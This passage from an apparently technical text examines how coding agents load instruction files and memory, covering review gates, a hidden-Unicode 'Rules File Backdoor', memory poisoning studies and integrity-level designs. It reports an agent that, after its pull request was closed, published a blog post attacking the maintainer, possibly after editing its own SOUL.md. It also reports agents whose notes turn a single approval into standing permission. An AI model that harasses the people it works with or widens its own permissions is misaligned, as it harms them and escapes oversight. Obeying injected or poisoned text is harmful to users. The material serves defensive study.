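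Project instruction files such as AGENTS.md have less support for signing and provenance. Claude Code keeps signature files for server-managed settings, but an administrator issues those centrally, while anyone on a team may edit AGENTS.md. Madatha wrote in June 2026 that developers copy project instruction files between repositories and trust them without a record of where they came from, and that nothing in the files shows which version somebody approved. Even files written to restrict agents can go unchecked. According to Microsoft's *Policy distribution and registries*, a design record for one of the company's agent toolkits, the toolkit loads any policy file with valid syntax without checking a signature, publisher or hash. The record calls this a "trust hole" and notes that the toolkit already contains the signing functions needed to close it.

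A developer has no file to hash when the system prompt is on a provider's server, as with Codex's system message. Madatha excludes the provider's infrastructure from the scope of his design. A provider could publish its system prompt with a signature and a version number, and outsiders could then see when the published text changed. They would still have to trust that the provider's server sent the same text to the model, because the signature covers only the published copy. Asking the model to repeat its instructions would provide weak evidence, since it may misquote them or refuse.

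## Human review of changes to instruction files

A signature can confirm that AGENTS.md is the text somebody approved, but it is only as useful as the review that preceded it. A *review gate* is a point where a change takes effect only after an authorized person approves it. The booking team could put one in the developer's session, where the agent asks permission before it writes to the file, or in the repository, where the maintainers decide whether to accept a proposed change. Either way, the gate depends on the reviewer seeing the text that the model will read and paying attention to it.

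### One write or one proposed change

*Session approval* covers a single write. Claude Code originally asked before running any command or changing any file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If the agent tries to add its time-zone line to AGENTS.md, the developer gets a prompt while fixing the date bug, and if she approves, the file on her disk changes immediately. Her authority to let an agent edit files on her own laptop may not extend to approving a standing instruction for the whole team.

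What the developer sees depends on how the agent makes the edit. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares the approval designs of current agents, notes that prompts for file edits usually include a preview of the changed lines, while most approval prompts show only a raw command on one line. She would therefore see the time-zone line if the agent used its file tool, but might not if a script made the same edit.

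An approval can also permit more than the write that prompted it. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, Copilot CLI and Codex offer a one-off approval alongside options that grant broader permission for the session or longer. A refusal may block less than the user intended, because agents are designed to try another approach after a denial. A developer who refuses an edit to AGENTS.md because she doesn't want a new standing rule may find the same rule in the agent's notes.

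In *repository review*, someone other than the author usually reads the whole proposed change, with no agent waiting for an answer. This protects the team's copy of the instruction file but not the developer's. If the agent has already edited AGENTS.md on the developer's laptop, the next session there loads the new line even if the maintainers later reject it. To protect both copies, a team also needs a local block or approval prompt.

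### From an edit to a merge

Suppose the agent commits the time-zone line together with the date fix. The booking team keeps its approved files on the main branch, which it has made a *protected branch*, so GitHub blocks unreviewed changes. The agent's commits go to a separate branch, and the developer opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge that branch into main. The pull request shows a *diff*, the lines that the change adds and removes.

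The CODEOWNERS file assigns paths in the repository to people or teams. In the booking repository, it assigns AGENTS.md to two maintainers. Because the pull request changes that file, GitHub asks both for a review, and the branch rules block the merge until at least one endorses the change by approving it. After the merge, every developer who updates their copy receives the line as part of the maintainers' instructions.

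GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request can't remove its own reviewer. An earlier pull request could remove that reviewer, however, so CODEOWNERS should also list an owner for itself. The rules should cancel an approval when somebody pushes another commit, since otherwise the maintainers may approve one version of AGENTS.md and merge another. Administrators may be able to bypass the rules unless the team applies the rules to them as well.

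GitHub doesn't let the author of a pull request approve it, but with an agent the recorded author may not be the person who wanted the change. For Copilot, the user who asked for the pull request can't approve it, and Copilot can't merge its own pull requests, according to *Instructions and Review*, part of a Microsoft course. This is a form of separation of duty, which Clark and Wilson made a formal rule. It is harder to apply to an agent that works on a laptop with the developer's saved login, because GitHub records the agent's actions under her account. If she is a code owner, the agent might be able to approve somebody else's pull request in her name.

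### The change to Grok's prompt

Changes to system prompts on a provider's server need human review too. On 14 May 2025, the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement on X the next day, xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its internal policies.

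xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, and the statement acknowledged that the change had circumvented it. The company announced further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It also announced a monitoring team that would work around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems miss, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on changes.

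Of these measures, only the checks on employees can stop a bad prompt before it takes effect. The monitoring team and outside readers can help get it noticed sooner. xAI did not explain how the change got past its review, so outsiders can't tell whether an employee could write directly to the live prompt or misused an emergency override. Either way, the review failed Anderson's criterion that a check must always be invoked. The booking repository would have the same weakness if an administrator could push straight to the main branch.

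### Which instructions a reviewing agent loads

Many teams have an agent comment on a pull request before a person reads it. That agent also loads instruction files. When a pull request changes AGENTS.md, the agent can load the approved version from the *base branch* or the proposed version from the *head branch*. If it loads the proposed version, it takes instructions from the text it is supposed to review. For example, if the new AGENTS.md included a rule that changes to clock settings need no comment, the agent might not comment on the line that most needed questioning. Loading the approved version avoids this, but then maintainers can't test a new review rule until they have merged it.

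Since July 2026, Copilot code review has read AGENTS.md, skills and its other custom instructions from the head branch instead of the base branch, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026). GitHub's stated reason is that teams can test new instructions without merging them first. By default, Copilot leaves only comments, which don't count towards the required approvals, according to GitHub's documentation. At worst, a comment is then missing or misleading, and a person still decides. But if a team configures Copilot to approve pull requests, a proposed AGENTS.md could influence an approval. Requiring a human code owner to approve changes to instruction files would limit the damage.

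Anthropic made the opposite choice for its GitHub action, which runs Claude Code inside a project's automated workflows. By default, only people with write access to the repository can start a run from an issue or pull request, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*. The action also restores the project's configuration from the base branch, according to the *Security* document in its repository. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, dates part of this protection to version 1.0.74, which restores the .claude folder and .mcp.json before Claude Code starts. The action keeps the proposed versions in a separate folder, where the agent can review them.

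The protection covers only the files on the restore list, so, as with write protection, the list has to include everything the scaffold would load. In April 2026 it included CLAUDE.md at the project's root but not files of that name in subfolders, which Claude Code also loads. In *fix*, the GitHub user mahangu (2026) proposed restoring those as well, and the proposal was still open in May. Anthropic also offers a lower-level version of the action that restores nothing. A team using that version would itself have to keep the approved files at the root of the working folder and put the proposed ones in a subfolder. *Security* recommends this arrangement for some workflows.

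### Files an agent may not propose to change

GitHub's agentic workflows, which run coding agents on a schedule or in response to events, check an agent's changes before any reviewer sees them. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the agent records its changes instead of opening a pull request itself, and a separate job with its own permissions compares them with a list of protected files. The list includes AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, the .github and .agents folders, and any other top-level folder whose name starts with a dot. It also includes CODEOWNERS, so the agent can't propose a change to who reviews its work, and README.md, because agents often read it as context.

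The team chooses what happens when the agent has changed one of these files:

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| "blocked" (the default) | The job fails and reports which files caused the failure |
| "fallback-to-issue" | The job opens an issue with a warning, and a person decides whether to apply the change |
| "allowed" | The change goes into the pull request like any other |

Under the default policy, one added line in AGENTS.md would also block the date fix. If the team excludes AGENTS.md from the agent's changes, the job drops that edit and proposes the rest. The team can also exempt AGENTS.md from protection if the workflow is meant to maintain that file. The documentation is not entirely consistent about the defaults. One passage lists all three instruction files as always protected, while a later table adds AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md depending on which agent runs the workflow. A team that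 uses several agents should test which files its workflow protects.

This list treats AGENTS.md the same way as the settings, whereas the protected paths in Claude Code and Codex leave the project's instruction file writable. The difference makes sense because these workflows often run unattended. By default, Anthropic's action also has Claude push its changes to a new branch and post a link, leaving the user to open the pull request.

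### Whether the reviewer sees what the model reads

A diff is useful only if it displays everything that has changed. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) showed that diffs of instruction files may not. Researchers at Pillar Security, where Karliner works, used invisible Unicode characters to hide instructions in a rules file that looked like ordinary coding advice. Some of these characters have legitimate uses, such as controlling the direction of text. In demonstrations of the technique, which Pillar named the "Rules File Backdoor", the model in Cursor and Copilot followed the hidden instructions without telling the developer. The characters were also invisible on the page where GitHub users approve pull requests.

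Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and maintained this after Pillar sent more details. GitHub replied that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. This argument has some merit, because users can see the code that the agent writes even if they can't see the instruction behind it. But someone reviewing the rules file can't see the hidden instruction either, and it affects every later session until somebody notices its results. Karliner's demonstrations show that the technique worked on both products, but not how often anyone has used it.

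On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) added a warning to files that contain hidden Unicode text, citing Pillar's report. It advises reviewers to open such a file in an editor that displays the characters and check that they are necessary.

The warning did not solve the problem of characters that are visible but misleading. Later that month, the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, described a test in *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025). A contributor had submitted a large cleanup that replaced one letter of a web address with an identical-looking letter from another alphabet. Neither reviewers nor automated checks detected the swap. GitHub's diff marked the line as changed, but a person looking at it couldn't tell what had changed. In AGENTS.md, a swapped letter could send the agent to a different document than the maintainers intended.

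curl responded with an automated check that scans every file in the repository and rejects characters outside a small approved set. The same check would suit an AGENTS.md written in English, while a team that writes in Japanese would need a much longer list of permitted characters. The team also has to make sure the check runs. Pull requests from GitHub's agentic workflows don't start a project's automated checks by default, so the maintainers would have to enable them or make the check a condition of merging.

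Reviewers can also miss text made up of ordinary characters. Instruction files are usually written in Markdown, and the formatted view omits comments that the model may still receive. Maintainers should therefore review the source text of AGENTS.md.

### Whether the reviewer pays attention

People who answer many prompts tend to stop reading them closely, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read a proposal more critically when they have a real decision to make.

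Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

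Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and may have been less careful than at work. The drop over the session could partly reflect differences between testers who saw the dangerous prompt early and those who saw it late. Still, the commands were obviously harmful, and a plausible sentence about time zones gives a tired developer much less reason to stop. The classifier's result also doesn't apply to AGENTS.md, because auto mode allows edits to that file without a prompt.

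Developers who review generated code carefully don't always look closely at an agent's actions before approving them. In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of respondents who carefully reviewed most or all generated code said they also often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of developers who knew of at least one incident or worrying practice often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The survey doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

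These results favour reviewing instruction files in the repository, where people seem to pay more attention. However, attention may fade there as well. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The data covered 11,429 reviews over seven months. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

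| Measure | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained only comments, so these approval rates are not directly comparable with the 97% for permission prompts. When Yu and colleagues instead split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first to 36.8% in the second. Pull requests did not get smaller over the period. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general, since the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

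Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. Their argument is not conclusive, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and all four agents in the main analysis received updates during 2025. The study did not measure code quality. The increase in approval was clearly distinguishable from zero for only one of the four agents, Copilot.

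None of this research measured reviews of instruction files, but a team can still make inattention less likely. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look after a long run of approvals by one person. The booking maintainers could also require edits to AGENTS.md to arrive in their own pull request. A reviewer is more likely to question the time-zone line when it is the only change than when it comes at the end of a long bug fix. Separate reviews take more time, however, especially when agents propose many edits.

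### What to check in a proposed edit

A reviewer also needs to know what to look for. verl-omni, an open-source machine-learning project, publishes rules for changing its AGENTS.md and the guides it links to. verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions*, adapted from the rules of two other projects, verl and vLLM, ends with a checklist for every such change:

- An agent would do the wrong thing without the new rule.
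- The rule doesn't contradict anything in the linked guides.
- It is in the right file, with project-wide rules in AGENTS.md and specialised ones in a guide.
- The author has removed or merged something to make room for it.
- AGENTS.md stays under 200 lines, and each guide under 300.
- The text doesn't depend on file paths that may change.
- Somebody has verified that an agent follows the instruction.

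The time-zone line might not be accepted, because verl-omni prefers fixing the code to adding a rule for a one-off incident, and the booking team could set the time zone in the tests. The limits on length also help with security, because a maintainer can reread a short file in full and notice a sentence that doesn't belong.

But the checklist is mainly about whether a rule is useful, and it doesn't cover who proposed the rule or where the claim behind it came from. A harmful instruction could satisfy every item by being short, consistent with the other guides and reliably obeyed. The booking maintainers could also require the author of an edit to name its source, and somebody other than the agent to confirm any factual claim. For the time-zone line, confirmation would mean running the tests once with the clock set to a different zone.

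## Keeping an agent's notes apart from human-written instructions

Reviewing every edit to AGENTS.md protects the maintainers' rules, but the booking team also wants its agent to remember how to start the test database. Most products give the agent its own notes for this, but a note might still act as an instruction.

### Files, permissions and authority

*Separate files* put human-written rules and the agent's notes in different places on the disk. *Separate write permissions* let the agent change its notes but not the rules. *Separate authority* means the model treats a note as a record of what the agent saw or heard. The model can use the note to inform a decision, but not as permission to do something the rules forbid.

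Suppose AGENTS.md also has an instruction to open a pull request for every change, and a sandbox makes the file read-only. A maintainer, whose login can bypass the branch rules, tells the agent to push an urgent fix directly to the main branch. The agent does so and writes in its notes, "The maintainer approved direct pushes."

The maintainer approved only one push, but the agent's note omits that limit. AGENTS.md is unchanged, the note is in the right file, and the agent had permission to write it. The next session loads both texts, and the note reads like an authorized exception to the rule about pull requests. If the maintainer starts the agent under the same login, its next fix could reach the main branch without review.

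The agent could also copy the same sentence into its notes from an outsider's comment on a web page it summarised. The files and permissions would again be correct, and the note could change what the agent does unless notes carried less authority than human-written instructions.

### How current products handle notes

The table compares six designs, based on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Google's *Auto Memory* for Gemini CLI, OpenAI's *Memories* for Codex, and *Memory blocks (core memory)* from Letta, a platform for building agents with lasting memory. The Copilot entries come from GitHub's documentation and its *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (2026).

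| Product | Who writes the notes | Where they are | How they reach the model | How a person inspects or deletes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The model, by default in local sessions | A folder for each project in the user's home directory | An index loads at the start, and the model opens other notes as needed | The /memory command or a text editor |
| Letta | The agent or the developer | Blocks that the developer manages through Letta's programming interface | All blocks come before the rest of the prompt, each with a label and description | Calls to the same interface |
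| Gemini CLI (experimental) | A background process drafts them and the user approves them | The project's memory folder or the user's own GEMINI.md | With the other memory files | An inbox before approval, the files afterwards |
| Codex | A background process, if the user turns it on | A memories folder in Codex's home directory | As developer instructions | The user can read the files, and /memories controls their use in one conversation |
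| Copilot | Copilot's agents | GitHub | Recent entries go into the prompt with references to code | Repository settings for shared facts, personal settings for preferences |
| OpenClaw | The agent | The working folder, beside AGENTS.md and SOUL.md | MEMORY.md goes into the system prompt | A text editor |

Claude Code keeps the agent's notes and human-written instructions in separate files but does little to separate their authority. Anthropic states that Claude treats both its own notes and CLAUDE.md as context. Each note has a type and the time of its last change. The types are facts about the user, feedback, project information and references to outside sources, which describe a note's subject and not whether its author could grant a permission. The agent can also write to both places. When a user asks it to remember something, it saves a note unless the user names CLAUDE.md, in which case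 it adds a line to that file.

Letta offers the clearest separation of write permissions. A developer can mark a block as read-only, which prevents the agent from updating it. In the prompt, however, read-only and writable blocks have the same format. The layout in Letta's documentation shows each block's label, description, size and contents, but not who may write to it. Letta's example of a policy block puts "This block is read-only" in the description, so the restriction reaches the model as ordinary text. Several agents can share a block, so one agent's mistake in a writable block reaches the others.

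OpenAI advises teams to keep required rules in AGENTS.md and to treat Codex's memories as an aid to recall. But OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), which describes the memory code in Codex's repository, calls the loading of notes "memory developer-instruction injection". This suggests that notes load under the developer role, which ranks above the user role that AGENTS.md has. If so, a generated note could outrank the maintainers' rules. An optional setting stops Codex from generating notes from conversations that used web search or outside tools. That would keep the web comment out of memory, but not the maintainer's permission for a single push.

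According to Google's *Memory Tool (save_memory)*, Gemini CLI's save_memory tool used to add the agent's notes to the same GEMINI.md file as the user's own instructions, under the heading "Gemini Added Memories". Google later replaced the tool with direct edits to memory files. The experimental Auto Memory feature searches past sessions for facts worth keeping and holds its drafts in an inbox until the user applies or discards them. Google says an approved draft can still end up in the user's GEMINI.md, so the file can still contain text that the agent wrote and the user approved.

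Copilot checks notes when it reads them. Each repository fact cites the lines of code that support it, and an agent has to compare the fact with those lines on the current branch before using it. GitHub tested this by planting false facts that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or missing lines. It reports that agents consistently noticed and corrected them, though it doesn't give the number of cases. The test covers only claims that code can refute. An agent couldn't use the code to check a note saying that a maintainer allowed direct pushes, for example. For personal preferences, which may cite a user's words, GitHub says only that Copilot uses its best judgment.

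The benefit of memory is a good reason to accept some of this risk. In GitHub's comparison on real work, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memories and 83% when it didn't.

### A SOUL.md open to two authors

OpenClaw has the weakest separation of the six, because the agent can rewrite its instruction files as well as its notes. A case from February 2026 shows how this affects authorship. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes a GitHub account that proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. When Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the pull request, the agent behind the account, which appeared to run on OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him.

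In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The Decoder quotes instructions in the agent's SOUL.md to have strong opinions and champion free speech. Shambaugh considers such lines a plausible cause of the post and believes the operator's claim that nobody planned it.

The same file contained the line "This file is yours to evolve" and a request that the agent tell the user about any change. A later reader of SOUL.md can't tell from the text alone whether the operator or the agent wrote the line about free speech. Either the agent followed a badly chosen instruction from the operator, or it added the line itself and the file no longer matched what its owner had approved. The request to report changes was advisory and left no record if the agent ignored it. A saved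 copy of the original file would have shown who wrote the line.

### Notes that become permission without an attacker

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) measured how often ordinary error produces a note like the one about direct pushes. Their title, *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, refers to a failure in which the agent's own memory creates a permission that nobody gave.

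In their tests, one model (the *writer*) reads an organisation's message history and maintains a memory. Another (the *executor*) later receives a request and the memory, but not the history. Ordinary code computes a hidden ledger from the valid approvals, and this ledger determines whether the request was in fact authorised. The histories contain remarks by people with no power to approve anything and rules that have been superseded, but no attacker.

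In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrows the permission to lunches only. A purchasing record, which cannot change permissions, later lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer copies this category into the memory as if it were part of the permission, and the executor orders $6,000 of refreshments.

The design separates two steps. Let *F* mean that the memory shows an unauthorised request as authorised, and *G* that the executor carries the request out. Among unauthorised requests, the share that goes wrong in this way is

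P(*F* and *G*) = P(*F*) × P(*G* | *F*).

Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as writers and two as executors on tasks in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. When writers updated structured records one step at a time, P(*F*) reached 45.4%. P(*G* | *F*) was 99.0%. After they replaced the faulty memory with a correct one and repeated the requests, the executors carried out 1 of 390.

The way a writer maintained the memory made a large difference:

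| Memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated step by step | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated step by step | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, updated step by step and rebuilt from the full history every three steps | 4.3% | 96.0% |

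A coding agent's notes usually grow through step-by-step updates, which is less safe than rebuilding them from the full message history. With step-by-step updates, an error stays in the notes because the writer never sees the earlier messages again. Rebuilding helps, but it requires the full history and up to three times as much input for the writer. Errors can also return quickly after a rebuild. In a small follow-up test, executors carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the rebuild came last and 48.1% when two more updates followed it.

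The 99.0% figure probably overstates the danger for the booking repository. The cases were synthetic, the executors had no evidence except the memory, and Cerruti and colleagues had chosen models that followed a correct memory perfectly. A coding agent would also see AGENTS.md, and the rule about pull requests might make it less likely to act on a false permission. The finding that all seven writers created false permissions in every domain is stronger.

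The agent's record of its own actions can have the same effect. When the researchers fed a log of the executor's decisions back into the history, writers created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with 4 in a control with neutral messages. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, while legitimate ones fell 14.3 points below the control. In the booking repository, an entry saying only that the agent pushed to main last week could later be mistaken for a standing permission.

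An agent's own text can also be mistaken for the user's instructions within a session. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a Codex user's report that a session summary presented the assistant's own plan as the user's authorisation.

The obvious remedies have drawbacks. One filter kept only records whose cited sources could all grant permission. It reduced unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because it deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague who could not grant them. Telling the memory writer to record only what an authorised approver had granted worked well in procurement and finance, but in cybersecurity it raised unauthorised actions from 10.5% to 20.4%. Writers there produced more malformed updates, which the system rejected, so withdrawn permissions stayed in the memory.

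### Notes that outsiders put there

An attacker can exploit the same route without touching an instruction file. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls this *memory poisoning* and describes four ways outside text can enter an agent's memory. The model may obey a request in the text to remember something, or it may judge the text worth keeping under a vague standing policy. The scaffold may save the text while compacting a long session. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable skill, including any step an outsider suggested.

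In each case the agent writes somewhere it has permission to write. Dash and colleagues trace the problem to nine weaknesses in models, prompts and scaffolds. These include vague rules about what to save and the lack of any check after the model decides to save a note and before the note is stored.

Researchers tested OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, both running on GPT-OSS-120B, with 3,240 cases. Each case placed harmful text in something the agent would read, such as a document or e-mail. The researchers then inspected the agent's memory and made a related request in a new session.

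| Result | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stored the harmful text | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Stored text influenced the later session | 17.40% | 64.70% |

The second row counts only cases in which the agent had stored the text. The chance of both steps happening is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes Agent, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results with equal weight for each type.

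Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in design. Hermes Agent saves notes more freely and puts them into every later system prompt, while the OpenClaw version they tested retrieved notes only when the model called a search tool. According to OpenClaw's documentation, MEMORY.md loads on the first turn, so an installation that works this way may be more exposed. Wang and colleagues found much higher rates on OpenClaw in their tests. The newer figures come from a single model, and much of the harmful text arrived in a block labelled as untrusted, so they aren't a forecast for other installations.

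The best of four prompt-injection detectors caught 84.44% of attacks that contained visible commands or repeated their message, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. For example, "The maintainer approved direct pushes" contains no command, so a detector has little to flag. Whether the sentence is harmful depends on who said it and how the agent later uses it.

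### Limiting what a note can be used for

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, build a memory that attaches authority to each statement. They rank statements by how much they would bind the agent:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission.

A description only reports what a source said. An attribute is a fact about somebody or something. Each stored statement *c* has a kind *κ*(*c*), which a model assigns from its content, and an authority *α*(*c*), which depends on the channel it came through. A user's own message can establish a permission, but a web page can establish only a description. The statement's effective level is the lower of the two:

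*λ*(*c*) = min(*κ*(*c*), *α*(*c*)).

When a request *q* arrives, a model given only the request classifies the kind of statement needed, *u*(*q*). The memory releases a stored statement *c* only if its kind, *λ*(*c*), ranks at least as high, so that *λ*(*c*) ≥ *u*(*q*). For anything above a description, the source must also have authority over the person concerned. A statement the agent writes while viewing a web page takes the page's low authority, an idea that goes back to Biba's integrity levels. Only an explicit user request to keep the statement can raise its authority.

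If the web page contains a claim that the maintainer approved direct pushes, SAFE-Mem stores the claim as a description. The agent can use it to report what the page said, but not to decide whether it may push to main.

The tests used the attack cases from Dash and colleagues with four models. Without a defence, harmful memories affected 26.7% of answers from GPT-5.6-terra and 49.8% from GPT-4o-mini. SAFE-Mem reduced these rates to 2.6% and 6.2%. It also improved the agents' recall of what users had asked them to remember, from 75.9% to 86.3% on GPT-5.6-terra and from 79.5% to 85.9% on GPT-4o-mini. A stricter design, TMA-NM, withheld everything derived from outside material. It blocked about as many attacks, but recall fell to 9.6% on both models.

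SAFE-Mem still stored the harmful text in 38.0% of cases on GPT-5.6-terra and 57.6% on GPT-4o-mini, but it kept that text out of the model's input when the request needed more authority. When Li, Kang and colleagues instead showed the models the same text with a label calling it a description, attacks succeeded in 6.2% and 19.6% of cases, respectively. The labels helped, but the weaker model still often followed the text, so a heading such as "Gemini Added Memories" may not reliably stop a model from treating notes as instructions.

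The evaluation doesn't cover coding agents. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched human labels 83.5% of the time. SAFE-Mem relies on the scaffold to record every channel correctly, and it doesn't check whether a statement is true, so the false claim about a time zone could pass as an accurate report of the web page.

The maintainer's one-off approval is harder still to handle because she did give permission in her own message. The labels record whom a permission covers but not how many times it applies, so if the writer extracts "direct pushes are approved" from her words alone, the broadened statement keeps her full authority. Cerruti and colleagues found the same gap in their source filter, which left false permissions for 5.4% of unauthorised requests, since a record can cite the right person and still get the limits wrong. SAFE-Mem links each statement to its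 original sentence, so a reviewer could at least compare the two.

### Does separate storage suffice?

The case for relying on separate files can be put as an argument:

1. The maintainers' rules and the agent's notes are in different files.
2. The agent can write only to its notes.
3. Notes contain information, while instruction files contain rules and permissions.
4. The model gives each text only the authority that its file deserves.
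5. So nothing the agent writes in its notes can change what it may do.

Premise 1 may hold at first but fail later, as notes move into the instruction file. In Gemini CLI, an approved draft can become part of GEMINI.md, and Claude Code adds to CLAUDE.md on request. Clark and Wilson's rules for controlled changes are relevant to deciding when a note should be moved into the instruction file.

Premise 2 needs an enforced rule. Letta's read-only blocks provide one, but Claude Code and Codex leave a project's instruction file writable by default.

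A statement of fact can have the same effect as an instruction, so Premise 3 is mistaken. An agent that reads and believes "The maintainer approved direct pushes" will take it as permission to push directly, even if the file is called a log or a notebook.

Premise 4 is the least secure, because both files end up in one input and the SAFE-Mem experiment with labels suggests that models distinguish the files' authority imperfectly. The maintainers can apply the branch rules to administrators too, so that GitHub rejects direct pushes whatever the notes contain. Permissions that no fixed check can express still depend on the model.

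Keeping an agent's notes apart from human-written instructions makes mistakes easier to find and undo, which is reason enough to separate them. A maintainer who suspects a bad note can read the agent's folder without sorting its lines from the team's rules, or delete the whole folder without losing any human instructions. If the agent has also changed AGENTS.md, she can restore the approved version from Git and leave useful notes in place. The owner of the matplotlib agent's SOUL.md would have had to work out who wrote each line before undoing the agent's changes.

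This reply is persuasive, but some products make the work harder. Claude Code's notes stay on each developer's machine, outside the repository, so maintainers never see them in a pull request and would have to ask every developer to check. OpenAI advises against relying on manual edits as the main way to control Codex's memories. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* says that asking Copilot to forget a memory stored on GitHub only downvotes it, and that permanent deletion requires GitHub's settings. Copilot deletes facts that go unused for 28 days, but successful use can restart that period, so a wrong note that agents keep relying on could last much longer.

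## Biba's integrity levels applied to agents

A claim on a web page can pass through an agent's notes into AGENTS.md even when rules and notes are in separate files. Kenneth Biba proposed rules against this kind of transfer in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. One of his examples was a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, but very few should be able to change it, because a false entry could disrupt military logistics in an emergency.

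### Three policies for reading and writing

Biba gives each process and each file an *integrity level*, a rank of trustworthiness. Let *i*(*s*) be the level of a process and *i*(*o*) the level of a file. Under *strict integrity*, the process may

- read the file only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*), and
- write to the file only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*).

Secrecy rules, the opposite of Biba's, let a process read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it, so that secrets can't move down.

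Suppose a process reads file *o*₁ and then writes to file *o*₂. The two rules together require

*i*(*o*₂) ≤ *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*₁),

so the text can't end up in a file that ranks above its source. The same holds for a chain of any length, because each step can only keep the level or lower it. Both rules are necessary. A ban on writing upwards would stop an untrusted program from editing AGENTS.md, but not a trusted program that had believed a false web page.

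The *low-water-mark* policy lets a process read anything, but reading a less trusted file lowers the process to that file's level:

*i*(*s*) becomes min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)).

The rule for writing stays the same and uses the new level.

The *ring* policy also lets a process read anything, but the process keeps its integrity level. Only the rule for writing applies, and the program itself has to check whatever it reads. A sandbox that makes AGENTS.md read-only works much like this, because it refuses writes to that file and allows writes to every unprotected file, regardless of what the agent has read.

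### The booking repository with four levels

Suppose the operator's own text has level 3, the reviewed AGENTS.md has level 2, the agent's notes have level 1 and the web page has level 0. The developer's request has level 2. Under the low-water-mark policy, a session that starts at level 3 goes as follows:

| What the agent reads | Its level afterwards | What it may write |
|---|---|---|
| Operator text (3) | 3 | Any file |
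| AGENTS.md and the developer's request (2) | 2 | AGENTS.md, its notes and anything lower |
| Its notes (1) | 1 | Its notes and anything lower |
| The web page (0) | 0 | Only files at level 0 |

The scaffold loads the notes at the start of the session, so the agent loses the right to edit AGENTS.md before it opens the web page. After reading the page, it also can't add the time-zone line to its notes. The line should be level 0 even if the agent saw the fault in the test output, because the page may have affected how the agent interpreted that output.

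The scaffold could save the line in a separate file at level 0. It could also let the agent write to its notes and lower the whole notes file to 0, but then every later session that loaded the notes would fall to 0 before doing any work. Biba considered a policy that lowers files this way and judged it unsuitable. The policy reveals improper changes without preventing them, and careless programs can eventually lower every file to the lowest level.

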